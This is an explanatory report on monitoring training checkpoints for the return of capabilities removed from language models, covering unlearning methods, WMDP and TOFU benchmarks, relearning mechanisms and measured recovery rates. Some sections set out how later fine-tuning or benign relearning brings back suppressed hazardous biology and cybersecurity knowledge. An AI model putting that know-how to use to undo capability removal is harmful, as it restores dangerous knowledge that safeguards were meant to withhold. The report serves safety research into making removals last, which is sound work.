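# Monitoring training checkpoints for the return of removed capabilities

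## Removed capabilities, later training and what a checkpoint can show

Capability removal means taking a particular skill or body of knowledge out of a language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Developers mostly do this for safety, and sometimes to meet a privacy or copyright claim. For example, they may want a model that can explain how vaccines work but cannot help someone build a biological weapon. The removal often does not last, because further training can bring the capability back, often quickly, even when the new data is unrelated to it. Checkpoint monitoring means testing the copies of the model that a developer saves during that further training, to catch the return while there is still time to act.

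A language model is a long list of numbers called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer takes in numbers for each token and computes new ones for the next layer. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, but the weights stay fixed unless the model is trained. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, made up of many neurons, transforms each token's numbers separately. Training gives the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next token (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

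Pretraining, the first and longest round of training, uses general text. Continued pretraining extends it, usually with a different mix of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Many developers call this second stage midtraining. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses narrower data, such as instructions paired with good answers. At intervals, the training software saves all the weights to disk as a checkpoint, which is a complete working model. A developer can ask it questions, read its activations, compare them with those of an earlier checkpoint, or train a copy a little further to see how it changes.

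### How developers remove a capability, and what stays in the weights

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is never to teach it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. They then deleted every training document that contained two or more of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version of the midtraining stage, a small classifier decided which of the flagged documents to delete. After such filtering, the weights hold no trace of the documents the filter caught, but they do hold what the model learned from any it missed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous text, only 44% of what it flags is actually hazardous, so a developer who wants to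 spare harmless biology has to let some hazardous text through. In their small test, which tried to keep a model trained on English and Spanish stories from learning Spanish, filtering lost much of its effect once even a little Spanish got past the filter.

Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights. The developer assembles a forget set, the data whose influence it wants to remove, and a retain set, the data whose influence it wants to keep. The crudest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, so each step makes the model worse at predicting that data. The damage spreads to other capabilities. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied gradient ascent to Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights. The model's score on a test of hazardous biology fell from 83% to 25%, the score expected from guessing,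 but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell from 82% to 28%.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks one layer and trains the model so that activations on hazardous text move toward a fixed random direction, while activations on general text stay where they were. It does this by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\|\phi(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\,\|\phi(t)-\phi_{\text{before}}(t)\|^2,$$

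where $\phi(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $u$ the random direction, $c$ how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ the weight given to leaving general text alone. The layers above then receive activations that no longer track what the hazardous text is about, so the model answers badly on it and much as before on everything else.

RMU can leave most of the network unchanged. Jin and colleagues, who use it as a clean-up step in their own method, train only MLP weights in a few early layers and freeze the attention heads and the output stage. Whatever those frozen weights contributed to the hazardous knowledge is still in the network.

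Pruning deletes neurons. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ranked the neurons of small language models by how distinctively they respond to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. One model's score for picking out names of people, places and organisations (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. The other half of the neurons kept their weights, including neurons that had responded to related ideas, and retraining rebuilt the concept. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, likewise found that fine-tuning restores much of what models specialised in mathematics and code lose when pruned.

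Newer methods decide before training where in the network the knowledge will be stored. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced one such method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Text from the target domain can change only a designated region of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer of their story model. They switched off the reserved part whenever the model trained on text known to be harmless, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. Unlabelled text could change any weight, but the target examples hidden in it mostly changed the reserved weights, which is the method's advantage over filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each sensitive domain its own removable module, so one training run yields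 both a model with virology knowledge and one without it.

Jin and colleagues' method, REX, does something similar with already pretrained mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models holds many alternative MLPs ("experts"), and a router picks a few for each token. REX adds eight experts per layer, steers the hazardous knowledge into them, and then removes them. Some of that knowledge remains in the original experts and in weights that all tokens share, such as attention, which is why the RMU clean-up is needed.

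### Suppression and erasure

Knowledge can be erased from a model's weights or only suppressed, which leaves it in the weights but keeps it out of the model's answers. A user who gets a wrong answer cannot tell which has happened.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) illustrates suppression in a small network that compresses a list of features into fewer hidden numbers and then reconstructs the list. Because the experimenters froze the compressing half and trained only the output half to stop reporting one feature, the hidden numbers carried that feature exactly as before. In networks where two features lay in opposite directions, resetting a few output constants to their old values was enough to restore detection. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a similar but less clear-cut case in language models, where "spurious unlearning neurons" come to block the display of the target knowledge during unlearning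 while the knowledge remains.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a model's behaviour to test whether unlearning had removed information or only hidden it. They fine-tuned the model on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. If the information were gone, learning one fact could not restore an unrelated one, but the fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

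Some early evidence suggested that CUT, a forerunner of RMU, did more than mask knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion in *The WMDP Benchmark* after training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on CUT-treated models. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at any layer. But a linear probe can find only information that a weighted sum of activations can pick out, and later results suggest that RMU does not erase the knowledge. Jin and colleagues put an RMU-treated Qwen3.5 through ordinary instruction tuning, with life-science material removed from the data, and its score on hazardous biology rose from 44% to 78%. With REX, the same model's score rose less, from 32% to 43%, but the score of another model, Intern-S2, rose from 30% to 55%.

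*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, classifies methods by what their designers intend. It lists RMU and pruning as suppression and gradient ascent as removal, but notes growing evidence that gradient ascent may also work as suppression in practice. For monitoring, a method's effect matters more than its intent, and the effect is a matter of degree. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level at which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not gone. Shilov and colleagues' relearning figures illustrate the range. They removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and counted how many tokens of biology text it took to match the performance of a model trained on the full dataset. It took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 to 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and 92 million after their own method.

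Even a filtered model gets there eventually, since anyone can teach it the subject. So "erased" cannot mean "impossible to relearn". The workable standard is a comparison with a model that never had the data, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet it. Formally, a method qualifies if

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau,$$

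where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set, and $\tau$ a tolerance. The $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution of outcomes, because two training runs on the same data never give quite the same model.

### Three models for comparison

A score from a single checkpoint means little without scores from three other models for comparison. The original model, from before removal, still has the target capability. The starting checkpoint is the model just after removal, when monitoring begins. The clean reference is trained from the outset without the target data.

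If $s$ is a checkpoint's score on some test of the target capability, its place on the scale is

$$\frac{s-s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{clean}}},$$

which gives 0 for a model that never learned the material and 1 for one that has all of it back. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, use this form for a measure taken from activations, but it suits any score. The clean reference is what stops a developer from reading too much into the raw number. As Yoon and colleagues observe, a model that never saw the forget set will still give some partly correct answers, and a model that refuses every question will score lower than that without having forgotten anything.

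In practice, developers often lack the clean reference, because making one means repeating the pretraining without the target data. Roland and colleagues call separate filtered models prohibitively expensive at the scale of the largest systems. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) also treats the retrained model as typically unavailable, even though it deals with data added in fine-tuning, where retraining is much cheaper. A developer who filtered the pretraining data has the opposite problem. The starting checkpoint serves as the clean reference, to the extent that the filter worked, but there is no original model to compare it with, because nobody trained one on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released both filtered and unfiltered models, which makes their 6.9-billion-weight models unusually useful for testing monitors.

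### Two test sets

Most of the evidence on returning capabilities comes from two collections of questions. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has four-way multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues avoided publishing dangerous material by asking about its precursors, neighbours and components. As a check, they held back 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to carry out the steps.

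The first version of the WMDP benchmark had 4,157 questions. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) counts 1,273 of these in the biology part. According to the project's notes, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, the project dropped some cybersecurity questions for length in April 2024, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. Scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

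WMDP targets a subject rather than a defined body of training text, so it has no clean reference. Jin and colleagues use the 25% chance level as the baseline instead. By that measure, RMU left Qwen3.5 with about a third of its original above-chance score on hazardous biology, and later fine-tuning raised this to about nine tenths. However, a model can beat chance without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A checkpoint that climbs from 30% to 45% may have recovered some virology, or it may have become better at multiple-choice tests.

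*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), avoids the problem by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. *TOFU* fine-tunes models on all 4,000 pairs and sets the task of making them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts appear in no other training data, a clean reference needs only a short fine-tuning run on the remaining authors. The main measure, the truth ratio, is the average probability a model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded true one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios with that of the clean reference.

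The control has a drawback. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on facts from a late fine-tuning stage overstate how well unlearning holds up, compared with tests on facts from pretraining. A monitor that works on TOFU still needs to be tested on knowledge that a model learned from thousands of scattered documents.

### The monitoring problem

A developer has a starting checkpoint $C_0$ and a series $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_n$ saved during later training. The developer needs to find the first checkpoint at which the target capability exceeds its level at $C_0$ by more than the measurement noise, early enough to stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint or repeat the removal. How early the developer can detect a rise depends partly on the spacing between checkpoints. Jin and colleagues tested their models after 10, 50, 100 and 250 million tokens, so they would have missed a rise that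 began just after 100 million until the test at 250 million.

Scores on a removed capability can rise during later training for two reasons, which need different fixes. The removal may have only suppressed the old knowledge, which has now resurfaced, in which case the removal was too shallow. Or the model may have learned the knowledge again from the new data, in which case the problem is the data, and a reference model never trained on that knowledge would have learned it too.

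When a removed capability returns after training on unrelated data, new learning is not a plausible explanation. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, recovered almost all of the lost performance of unlearned models by training on unrelated data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text and saw no gain in hazardous biology, while models treated with circuit breaking rapidly lost their protection. Circuit breaking scrambles activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does.

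For mixed data, which is harder to handle, Song and colleagues give the clean reference exactly the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. They then subtract the reference's gain from the unlearned model's and count only the excess as revival. Without a clean reference, a developer can use Deeb and Roger's method of testing the model on facts that the new data neither contains nor implies. That requires knowing what is in the new data, and finding this out is itself a filtering problem when a continued-pretraining corpus has billions of tokens.

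## What happens inside a model when a removed concept comes back

The removal method determines what is left behind in the network and where, so it also determines which layers, neurons or weights a developer should watch at each checkpoint for the concept's return.

### Rebuilding a concept in other neurons

The pruning experiment by Lo and colleagues was an early attempt to follow a removed concept through retraining. They used three models that were small even in early 2024: DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million), and a 12-layer GPT-2. They fine-tuned each one to label names in news text.

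To find the neurons that carry place names, they compared each neuron's average activation on words for places with its average on other words. For a concept $z$, they computed

$$r(z)=\sum_{z'\neq z}\,|q(z)-q(z')|,$$

where $q(z)$ lists every neuron's average activation over the words labelled $z$, and the sum runs over the other labels. They sorted the neurons by their entries in $r(z)$ and turned each neuron's rank into a "saliency" between 0 and 1, with the top 100 neurons scoring 1.0. Because the formula takes absolute differences, a neuron that goes quiet on place names can rank as high as one that responds to them. And because saliency is a rank, some neurons score 1.0 even in a model that has lost the concept altogether. Saliency can show where a concept is strongest, but not whether it has come back.

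The experimenters retrained the pruned models, which had lost the most salient half of their neurons, on the naming task with the same labelled text. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, recovered from 0.034 to 0.915 in two epochs (passes through the training data) and reached 0.928 after eight, close to the original 0.937. The retraining text contained many labelled place names, so this recovery shows how readily the surviving neurons relearn a concept from direct examples, but not that the concept would return under unrelated training.

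The concept came back partly in earlier layers of DistilBERT. Before pruning, layer 6, the last one, held 22% of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5, and layer 4 held 14%. After retraining, layer 6's share fell to 9% and layer 4's rose to 20%, the largest of any layer. Average saliency was still highest in layers 5 and 6, but neurons in layers 3 and 4 now responded to place names too, including ambiguous ones such as "Quincy", which can be a city or a person.

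Results from the other two models give less support for a move to earlier layers. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across layers, and the last layer's share of salient neurons rose from under 1% to 11%, the opposite of what happened in DistilBERT. For DistilGPT2, two published tables give different figures for the last layer's share in the fine-tuned model before pruning, 26% in one and 7% in the other.

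Lo and colleagues also examined which neurons took over the removed concept. For each neuron, they compared the five words that activated it most before pruning with the top five after retraining. Neurons that picked up place names tended to be ones that had responded to something similar, though the researchers call this only a tendency because the results varied widely between neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight it responded to a mixture of old and new words, including "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze" and "Egyptian".

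Lo and colleagues ran their control experiment, which pruned neurons at random, only on DistilGPT2. Random pruning cut the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while pruning the place-name neurons cut it only from 0.434 to 0.385. They emphasise that the model recovered more slowly after random pruning, which they take as a sign that concept pruning triggers more directed repair. But concept pruning did less harm than random pruning, so it probably did not remove most of what the model was using. The DistilBERT result is more convincing evidence of removal, but it has no random control.

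The paper lists its small set of models among its limitations, since other sizes and architectures may relearn differently. It proposes monitoring re-emerging concepts as future work and suggests that developers may need to repeat the edit during retraining to keep earlier layers from relearning the concept.

A concept can also return to its original location. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied how GPT-2-small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". Earlier research had traced this skill to a small group of attention heads, some of which copy a name to the output while others stop the model from repeating "Mark". They ruined the skill by fine-tuning the model on sentences with wrong endings. When they retrained it on correct sentences, the same heads resumed their old functions,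 more strongly than before. A second skill, completing a range of years with a larger number, followed the same pattern. The result probably differs from the DistilBERT one because the bad training data distorted these heads but did not delete them. Most unlearning methods also leave the old components in place, so when they fail, the concept may be more likely to return to those components than to move to new neurons.

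### Behaviour changes long before representations do

If unlearning leaves the components in place, it matters how long they retain the knowledge after the model stops showing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what there was to forget. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on for four levels, producing 16 tokens. Every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol. The other three expansions (the "deleted" rules) were absent from the fine-tuning data but were not penalised.

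The deleted rules' share of the model's output soon fell from a half to nearly zero, first at the bottom level of the grammar and then at each higher level, with each level taking about 1.7 times as long as the one below. When the experimenters replaced an expansion in the input with a deleted synonym, the model's activations barely changed, which means the model still treated the two as equivalent. It began to distinguish them only after orders of magnitude more training steps. In the meantime, it could still predict the next token correctly when the context was full of deleted rules. But when given half a sequence that contained deleted rules, it did not use them in the half it wrote, so a test that only prompted the model with the removed material would have missed what it had retained.

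The two times depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each weight update:

$$t_{\text{behaviour}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{representation}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^{2}}.$$

Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step. The new data push the model's behaviour steadily in one direction, so after $t$ steps the weights have moved about $\eta t$. The old representations face no steady push and wear away only through random differences between batches of training data. Random steps partly cancel, so the net movement is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a distance $d$ therefore takes $d/\eta$ steps when the push is steady and $(d/\eta)^2$ when the steps are random. Cutting the learning rate to a third triples the time until the behaviour stops, but makes the representations last nine times as long.

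Runs at three learning rates fitted both formulas. Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens the model had already made very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, which supports the idea that noise causes the decay. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights toward zero, could make the representations disappear faster. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values delayed the disappearance, and a strong enough pull prevented it.

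The experimenters found a similar pattern in a model of about 34 million weights, which they pretrained on passages mixing English and French sentences, then fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from the model's output well before step 100, but the model's ability to tell a coherent French sentence from a shuffled one began to fade only after step 100. When they returned to bilingual training from the checkpoint at step 100, French came back almost immediately. From checkpoints at step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as learning French did in a model that had never seen it. Behaviour and representations showed the same separation with English and Turkish. The experimenters also fine-tuned two larger open models for writing code to drop certain formatting styles, and in those models the separation appeared only "in limited cases".

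In the grammar model, too, surviving knowledge made relearning faster. After the behaviour had stopped but before the representations faded, the model relearned deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. Bottom-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because they are very easy to learn and the fine-tuned model first had to undo the suppression. By the last checkpoint, only the top-level rules were still faster to relearn than to learn from scratch. This test used a single training run. Relearning also slowed while the representations were still almost intact, so the number of steps to recovery in a relearning test reflects the depth of the suppression as well as the loss of knowledge.

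Luo and colleagues studied training on narrower data, not an algorithm designed to remove knowledge, but unlearned language models show signs of the same split. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning, in five languages. The activations stay very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge sharply after that. The paper concludes that unlearning mostly changes how the model turns knowledge into output, and leaves the earlier encoding of the sensitive material largely intact.

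The experiments in *Erase or Hide?* look more closely at what blocks the output. They score each neuron's influence on a correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A=h\times\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and the second factor says how much a small increase in it would raise the probability of the answer. Positive scores mean that the neuron supports the correct answer, and negative scores that it opposes it. Erasing a fact should reduce the support. In most of the unlearned models, the growth in opposition was much larger than the drop in support. With one common method, gradient difference, the opposition was concentrated in the parts of the attention heads that decide which tokens to connect.

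Later training disturbed this balance. The experimenters retrained unlearned Llama models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, the neurons' scores before and after retraining had a correlation of 0.73, and accuracy on the facts left out of retraining rose from 0% to 68%. In models unlearned with NPO, the correlation was 0.87 and accuracy reached only 18%. These results fit the idea that knowledge returns when the blocking breaks down. Gradient difference fits it less well, because its correlation was about the same as NPO's but accuracy reached 48%.

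The evidence from training on unrelated data is weaker. The test used multiple-choice questions with three options that the unlearned models had got wrong, so a model that started guessing at random would score about 33%. After training on 1,000 general instructions, only one of the 12 combinations of model and existing unlearning method scored clearly above that.

### Why unrelated training can reverse a removal

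Blocking explains how knowledge can survive, but not why training on something else would unblock it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations. The removal may be so slight that almost any disturbance undoes it, or training on other concepts may specifically push the weights back toward their old values.

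One experiment studied the return of removed concepts in two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the weights. The input is a list of true-or-false variables, and the network is trained to detect whether at least one of several clauses holds. One such clause is that variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true. Each clause represents a concept. The experimenters removed a target clause, then fine-tuned the network only on the other clauses. They counted the target as recovered if the network detected it at least 80% of the time within 60 epochs.

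The three removal methods compared were gradient ascent, the task-vector method, and distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the original network on everything except the target clause.

| Removal method | Target recovered, clauses with separate variables | Target recovered, clauses with shared variables |
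|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% of runs | 83% of runs |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the weights that encode the clauses almost unchanged. The distilled network started from random weights and developed a different encoding, so later training had little to restore.

To tell a push back from random drift, Kodama and colleagues took the weights connecting each neuron to each clause's variables. They called the change between the original and erased weights $d_0$, and the change made by later fine-tuning $d_f$. They then split $d_f$ into a part along the line of $d_0$, written $d_f^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, and computed the parallel fraction

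$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}.$$

After task-vector removal and fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, the averages were between 0.96 and 1.00. The experimenters conclude that random drift alone cannot explain the recovery and that the network tends to return to its original encoding.

The fraction is a ratio of lengths, however, so it has no sign. Weights that move straight back toward the original score 1, and so do weights that move further away from it along the same line. The evidence for a move back is that the network could detect the target again. A signed version would measure the direction itself:

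$$\frac{d_f\cdot(w_{\text{original}}-w_{\text{erased}})}{\|d_f\|\;\|w_{\text{original}}-w_{\text{erased}}\|}.$$

This gives 1 for a move straight back and −1 for a deeper erasure.

The high values also need to be compared with a fair baseline. Even random directions would average about 0.3 to 0.4, because each vector has only four to eight entries, one per variable in the clause. And the weights for clauses that nobody had tried to remove scored almost as high as those for the target. This may be because the variables in a clause have interchangeable roles, so any training tends to move their weights up or down together. The gradient-ascent results are stronger evidence because, when clauses shared variables, the fraction after unrelated fine-tuning was 0.98 for target clauses and about 0.8 for the others.

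Recovery was also more common when clauses shared variables, which suggests that "unrelated" data bring back a capability partly because of what they share with the target. In language models, the shared feature can be syntax rather than topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the cause when models recover forgotten content from harmless data that contain none of it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a more general theory. They study how fine-tuning undoes safety training, but their mathematics applies to any division of answers into wanted and unwanted. For a model after unlearning, the unwanted answers are those that show the target knowledge. Let $\pi^+$ be the probability of a wanted answer and $\pi^-$ that of an unwanted one. In the simplest case, a training step changes $\pi^+$ in proportion to

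$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[-\pi^+\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^+)^2+\pi^-\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^-)^2+\langle\tilde\pi^+-\tilde\pi^-,\,p\rangle\Big],$$

where $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ are the model's next-token probabilities within wanted and unwanted answers, and $p$ is the distribution of tokens in the new training data. The last term is the pull of the new data. The two sums, which Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, depend only on the model's current state. They push toward unwanted answers most strongly when the model nearly always gives wanted ones and when those answers are all alike. By this reasoning, a model that meets every question on the removed subject with the same stock refusal should be especially prone to relapse.

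The factor $\pi^+\pi^-$ is about 0.01 when 1% of answers show the target knowledge and 0.25 when half do. All else being equal, the behaviour would then change about 25 times faster at the halfway point than when 1% do, so a test score could stay flat over many checkpoints before it rose sharply. The formula is an approximation for small training steps, and it assumes that the way training on one example affects the model's output on others stays roughly stable.

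### Where to look in each checkpoint

After pruning, a developer has to search the whole network again. Checking only DistilBERT's last layer would have missed much of the concept's return, and checking only the deleted neurons would have missed all of it. Repeating the search at every checkpoint is slow. Lo and colleagues took 3.5 hours to rank the neurons and find the words that activated them, compared with about an hour for a full cycle of fine-tuning, pruning and retraining.

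After suppression, a probe on the middle layers can already score near its maximum at the starting checkpoint, leaving it no room to rise. It may be better to monitor the suppression itself. *Erase or Hide?* does this with the logit lens, which passes a middle layer's activations directly through the model's output stage to see which answer they favour. In a Llama model after gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 ranked the correct answer above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time, whereas a model without the knowledge would do so 50% of the time. Such a low score indicates active suppression, and a rise toward 50% at later checkpoints would suggest that the suppression was weakening. A single reading of 50% would be ambiguous, because a model that had lost the knowledge would score the same. The best layers to monitor depend on the removal method. RMU, for example, intervenes earlier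 in the network.

A developer who has kept the original model could also apply the signed measure to the weights, without any test questions, by checking whether each new checkpoint has moved from the starting checkpoint back toward the original. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work. In a model with billions of weights, most of the movement in later training would be unrelated to the target capability, so the developer would probably have to compare only the weights that the removal changed most.

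## How quickly removed capabilities return under ordinary training

Developers can space tests further apart when a removed capability returns more slowly. In published measurements, some capabilities returned within a few dozen training steps, while others showed no measurable return. The removal method and the new training data both explain much of this variation.

### A fine-tuning run of 250 million tokens

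Jin and colleagues come closest to measuring what a developer would see in ordinary post-training. They took models treated with REX, RMU and other unlearning methods and trained all their weights on the same instruction data, in the same order, with the life-science parts removed. Training lasted 500 steps of about 500,000 tokens each, and they tested the models at 0, 10, 50, 100 and 250 million tokens (steps 0, 20, 100, 200 and 500). They plot all five points but tabulate only the first and last.

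After training on Qwen3.5, the RMU model scored 78.3% on WMDP biology, close to the original model's 83.2%, while the REX model scored 42.8%. The same training raised the original model's score only to 84.0%, so the new data added little to a model that already had the biology knowledge.

To compare methods that start from different scores, Jin and colleagues compute how much of the removal survives, the "kept share":

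$$\frac{W_B-W_{250\text{M}}}{W_B-W_0}.$$

Here $W_B$ is the original model's score, $W_0$ is the score at the starting checkpoint and $W_{250\text{M}}$ is the score after 250 million tokens. For RMU on Qwen3.5, the kept share is 4.9/39.1, or 13%. For REX it is 40.4/50.8, or 80%. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning, with the kept share in brackets.

| Model and subject | Original model | RMU | REX, experts attached during fine-tuning | REX, experts cut before fine-tuning |
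|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 44.1 → 78.3 (13%) | 32.4 → 42.8 (80%) | 32.4 → 63.0 (40%) |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 37.4 → 82.0 (3%) | 29.6 → 55.0 (53%) | 29.6 → 64.6 (35%) |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 29.2 → 60.8 (36%) | 33.6 → 41.3 (83%) | 33.6 → 55.7 (51%) |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.5 → 40.6 (56%) | 28.2 → 27.3 (103%) | 28.2 → 35.9 (74%) |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 35.7 → 51.2 (33%) | 26.3 → 29.8 (89%) | 26.3 → 35.9 (71%) |
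| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 26.8 → 35.7 (63%) | 29.4 → 34.0 (79%) | 29.4 → 35.7 (71%) |

A low score right after removal is a poor predictor of the score after fine-tuning. On Gemma 4, gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, lowered the biology score to 28.6%, further than either RMU or REX did. After fine-tuning, the score was 77.4%, a kept share of 3%.

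The kept share can also make a weak method look effective. NPO, another unlearning method, lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only to 76.4%, and the score was 76.0% after fine-tuning. NPO's kept share is therefore 106%, although the model still had nearly all the hazardous knowledge. The cybersecurity shares are less precise than the biology ones because the original models scored lower on cybersecurity, so one point on the test changes the REX share by three to five percentage points.

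Fine-tuning restored some harmless biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. REX had lowered Qwen3.5's average on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU from 86.9% to 66.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 72.8%. A developer would welcome that gain on its own, but the same run also produced the ten-point rise on WMDP.

### Training with the removable experts attached

The REX and RMU figures come from slightly different setups, because only the REX model has experts that can be removed. Jin and colleagues put those experts back before fine-tuning and removed them again afterward. During fine-tuning, the router sent text related to the target subject to those experts, so removing them also removed much of what the model had relearned.

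The 42.8% therefore applies to a developer finishing its own model. Someone who downloads the released model does not have the removable experts. Jin and colleagues came closest to testing that case in an ablation where they removed the experts before running the same fine-tuning. Qwen3.5's biology score rose to 63.0%, which lowers the kept share from 80% to 40%. That is still better than RMU on biology, but on cybersecurity with Gemma 4, both methods ended at 35.7%.

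Even the ablation may understate what an outsider could recover. It started from the base model at 32.4%, whereas an outsider would start from the released model, which is already at 42.8% after one round of fine-tuning. An outsider could also train on biology text, which the experiment left out.

Training with the experts attached complicates monitoring too. Every checkpoint still contains them, and at the end of the run the full Qwen3.5 model scored 81.7% on hazardous biology. Developers would learn almost nothing about the model they plan to release by testing a checkpoint as saved. Jin and colleagues therefore scored each checkpoint twice, once as saved and once with the router blocked from using the removable experts. In the two settings where they compared blocking the experts with physically removing them, the scores agreed to within one standard error. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes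 a later model that also uses REX with the experts attached for training and removed at deployment, so its checkpoints need to be scored the same way.

### Loosely related text can be enough

In benign relearning, training on harmless data that do not contain the removed material brings it back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this as an attack in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, but a developer could cause it by accident. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write general paragraphs from the articles, making sure that none directly answered a test question. They fine-tuned unlearned models on these paragraphs, then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 10.

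The original model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent cut this to 1.67, and training on the harmless paragraphs raised it to 5.2. The same training raised the average from 1.09 to 5.2 after gradient difference and from 1 to 5.08 after NPO. In each case the model regained about five sixths of what it had lost. Some of that gain probably reflects better fluency. One unlearned model's reply to a question about influenza was barely English, and a grader would score any readable answer higher.

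A test on TOFU's invented authors avoids this problem because it looks for an exact string. Hu and colleagues made a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten authors, fine-tuned it on questions about them that never mentioned a particular book by each, then checked whether the missing titles came back. The success rate passed 70% when the unlearning had been brief, but longer unlearning made the titles harder to recover. Beyond about 40 steps of relearning, the success rate fell for every version of the unlearned model.

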